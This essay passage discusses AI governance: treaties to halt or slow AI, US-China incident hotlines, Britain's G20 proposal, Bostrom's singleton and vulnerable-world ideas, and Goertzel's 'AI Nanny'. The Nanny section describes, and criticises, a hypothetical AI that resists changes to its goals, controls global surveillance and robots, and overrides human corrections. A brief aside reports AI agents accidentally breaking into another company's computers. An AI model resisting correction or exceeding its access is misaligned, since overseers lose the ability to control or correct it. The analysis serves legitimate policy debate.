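They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems for years, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. A cautious project under worldwide monitoring might then build more capable AI. But either the American or the Chinese government could veto this, so an unnecessary halt might continue because it suited one of them. The opposite danger is that a country leaves the treaty and starts racing. To slow it down, the council could limit how many chips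 the world makes each year.

The treaty would be harder to enforce now than when Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. They focused on training because existing models did not seem capable of much AI research. They warned that once a model could automate a substantial part of that research, inspectors would also have to control how it was used, which would be more intrusive. By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, so a treaty written today would probably need to control use as well.

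### Plan A

Governments could also agree to slow AI development without halting it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Lifland uses the name Plan S for the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, and considers either plan a reasonable aim for negotiations.

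Governments in Plan A negotiate severe limits on AI progress and robot production, but world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, and a "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the wealth. At that rate, about 70% a year, output doubles every 16 months, compared with about every twenty years for most of the past century. Plan A therefore delays superintelligence but accepts explosive economic growth, which would leave governments far less time than they have ever had to notice problems and respond.

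Cheating would bring less advantage under Plan A than under a complete halt. If a country hid 100,000 chips while declared projects elsewhere used ten million to develop AI, the hidden chips would add only 1%. Under a halt, the same 100,000 chips would be 6,250 times the size of the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, and nobody else's models would be improving.

A halt is better than Plan A if the agreement collapses, because under Plan A companies would already have advanced models and many chips, and could start racing at once. The draft treaty shares some of this weakness because it lets data centres keep running. Scher and colleagues note that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because too much useful AI would be lost.

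One reader replied to the announcement of Plan A by objecting that the plan assumes a political change unlikely to happen by 2028. American leaders would have to believe in a race to superintelligence and make AI central to their China policy, but most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also thinks that a government convinced of the danger would nationalise the AI companies. This would make a treaty easier to carry out, since a state can give orders to a laboratory it owns, but it would also put the most powerful AI under one president's control.

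In the scenario, governments reach an international deal before they seriously regulate AI at home. Lifland and colleagues have since suggested that starting with domestic rules and extending them to other countries may be better. The United States would then have more than a promise to offer in negotiations.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China took a small step toward cooperation on AI when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council confirmed both but used the term "AI" instead of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The next exchange was due by the end of November.

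These statements do not commit either country to slow down. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met. Economic officials had also discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

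A hotline could still prevent a disaster. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, China might mistake it for an attack. The two governments would also have to work out what counts as an incident and what evidence to share, which would be useful practice for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and signed their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles nine years later.

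In September the American and Chinese governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). But a hotline is useful only if somebody answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

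It is hard to judge from public statements how much the Chinese or US government wants to slow AI. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi said AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Xi's remark is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that he wants to slow AI, since Stalin approved a proposal for nuclear inspections while his scientists were building a bomb.

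Britain has proposed an agreement among more countries. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an honest broker for a global deal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI. Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four guardrails:

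- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In a letter that Burnham read to the committee, the institute wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, but that it was highly uncertain whether AI could do this without any human involvement, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

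None of the guardrails limits the speed of AI development. The one on human control could require developers to stop if governments took it literally, but the announcement includes no test of control and no penalty for losing it. The G20 works by consensus and can't force its members to comply. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

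The British government wants an international agreement on AI before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The drawback is that one reluctant government could block the agreement, whereas Britain could regulate Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, on its own. Other countries could also copy a British law that worked.

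### Is a long slowdown feasible?

Amodei considers a pause infeasible, but says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States could probably make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that only an international slowdown could last long enough.

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. If Amodei is right about both the length of the American lead and the time needed for safety research, the United States could do most of the work alone. If the research takes ten years, even a pause agreed with China would be too short unless the agreement also covered everyone else who might catch up.

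Amodei's case is strongest as a description of current politics. By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had promised the other to slow anything, and Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their own treaty doesn't exist. But a serious accident might persuade both governments within weeks, and inspectors can't be trained that fast. The early stages of the draft treaty, openness and confidence-building, would be useful whether Amodei or Scher and colleagues are right.

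If Amodei is right that a long joint slowdown is infeasible, and Lifland is right that nothing less would make the risk very small, then no available policy would achieve that. People would have to choose between living with a substantial risk and looking for a stronger form of control.

### One authority over the world

The strongest form of control is what Nick Bostrom called a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and can effectively control the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also included a set of global norms, if it came with effective means of enforcement. A treaty would therefore become a singleton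 if its members could neither defy it nor leave.

Bostrom argued that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers can't, such as states building dangerous weapons because they expect their rivals to. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because political units have grown over history from bands to nations and international organisations. This trend is weaker evidence than it looks, since empires have also broken up, and the world has about three times as many independent states as in 1945.

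A singleton by definition has enough power to hold back AI, but its rulers might not want to. Even with no rival to fear, they might build superintelligence to get longer lives, greater wealth or more reliable police, and nobody outside could stop them.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gave a reason why people might need such an authority anyway. He compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thought they might have avoided black ones so far more through luck than care.

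His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people leave what he called the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. States have limited ability to stop people from committing acts that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way of solving problems that require every state to cooperate.
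3. People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He thought it unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

Black balls could be dangerous in different ways. Bostrom imagined that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that would be about 8,300 people worldwide, and the police would need a probability of about 99.9987% of stopping each of them to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. Other black balls would tempt governments to strike first, let millions of people each do a little harm that added up to a catastrophe,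 or destroy civilisation through an unforeseen accident.

Superintelligence could be dangerous in more than one of these ways. Developers might build it because they feared rivals would, or lose control of it by accident. If algorithms became efficient enough for people to train it on home computers, it would also resemble the easy bomb. Scher and colleagues want to ban research to prevent this.

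Bostrom doubted that people could avoid black balls just by giving up research or changing everyone's motives, so he concentrated on global governance and on policing that could stop almost any crime before it happened. Neither is enough alone. Perfect policing in 190 countries would be useless if another country let people make the bomb. Global governance without close policing could stop a race between states but would miss someone making the bomb in a basement.

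To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. He ironically called it a "freedom tag". Computers would examine the recordings, and if they detected something suspicious, a human officer would take a look and could send the police. Bostrom did not recommend introducing this system. He argued that a vulnerable world would be one reason for surveillance and global governance, to weigh against the reasons for opposing them.

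Such surveillance would be excessive for AI as it is in 2026. Training a frontier model requires thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors can monitor data centres without watching people in their homes. The case for watching homes would become strong only if dangerous AI became cheap. Much therefore depends on limiting AI while inspectors can still do so by counting chips.

### Power that nobody can remove

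In his 2006 paper Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Two years later, in *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan explained why such a failure might last. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war, and the Soviet Union came under leaders who no longer wanted to rule as Stalin had, partly because they could see that freer countries were richer. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemy and no freer country for its subjects to envy. Better surveillance would help it find opponents before they could organise. Caplan guessed at a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

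Caplan's 5% is only a guess, but a small yearly risk adds up. Suppose a world authority had a 0.5% chance each year of turning into a tyranny that nobody could remove. The chance would be about 10% over twenty years and 39% over a century. If the authority eliminated a 10% risk of extinction, and the tyranny would be as bad as extinction, the risk it added in the first twenty years would nearly cancel its benefit.

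Many people would reject that last assumption. Someone living under a tyranny might still have a family, friends and some pleasures, and even a tyranny that lasted for 500 years could end, whereas extinction is permanent. But if machines did the policing and the ruler no longer needed people to obey orders, a tyranny might not end in the ways that earlier ones did. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), counts both extinction and a dystopia from which humanity could never recover as existential catastrophes.

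Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection to their treaty. They admit that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they think that racing to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good reply if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon, but if it were a century away, people would accept the treaty's risks long before they gained its main benefit.

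It would help to have constitutional limits on a world authority, which could be responsible only for advanced AI, answer to independent courts and expire after twenty years unless most states renewed it. But someone would have to be able to enforce these limits. If states kept enough force to remove a corrupt authority, some could also defy an honest one, and it would not strictly be a singleton. If they gave up that force, they would have to rely on the authority to step down willingly when its term ended. A treaty between armed states enforces restraint less reliably, but its mistakes are much easier to undo.

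### An AI Nanny

A machine with fixed goals might seem safer than a human ruler, because it would not want a palace or an heir. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explored this possibility in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* He was less interested in preventing a singularity for ever than in giving people time to prepare for one. His AI Nanny would have the following features:

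- intelligence somewhat above the human level, perhaps as far above people as people are above apes;
- connections to powerful surveillance systems around the world;
- control of a large number of robots, with links to automated buildings, factories and vehicles;
- a set of explicit goals, and a way of choosing actions by calculating which would best achieve them.

Its designers would program these goals in advance:

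- It should strongly resist changing its goals or raising its own intelligence quickly.
- It should help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods.
- It should prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals.
- It should avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them beforehand.
- It should be open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misinterpreted its goals.
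- It should hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel thought a Nanny might be easier to make safe than an AI that kept improving itself. The idea has some merit, because engineers would need to understand one slowly changing machine instead of a long series of successors, each designed by the one before.

The main objection is that building the Nanny may bring about the singularity it is meant to hold off. Its makers would have to create a machine more intelligent than themselves, give it control of robots and surveillance everywhere, and get its goals right before they switched it on. If they knew how to do all this, they would already have solved much of the problem the Nanny was meant to give them time to solve, and if they went ahead without knowing, they would create the danger they wanted to avoid. A race to build the first Nanny would also resemble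 other races to build superhuman AI, since the winner would choose the goals for everyone.

The goals may also conflict. To stop others from building a stronger machine, the Nanny would have to detect increasingly clever attempts to hide one. If a secret project began to overtake the Nanny, it would have to become more intelligent quickly or fail to protect its other goals. The rule about majority opinion is also hard to apply, because the Nanny would have to predict how people would judge actions they had never heard of. If it controlled most of their information, it could also change their opinions.

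A machine's goals might not stay exactly as its designers intended for two hundred years. Even a 0.1% chance each year of a serious and lasting failure would add up to about 18% over that period. Success would end with a more intelligent AI in charge, so the plan would delay a singularity without avoiding one. People would also stop setting the pace and direction of change as soon as the Nanny took over, which would put them in a perhaps comfortable but post-singularity regime.

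People could use less capable AI for part of the job. An inspector might use it to search records of chip use for signs of a forbidden training run, then decide what to do about any it finds. The system might miss some cheating, but people could check its work, replace it or switch it off. They could only tell a Nanny that it had misunderstood its goals, and the Nanny would decide whether they were right.
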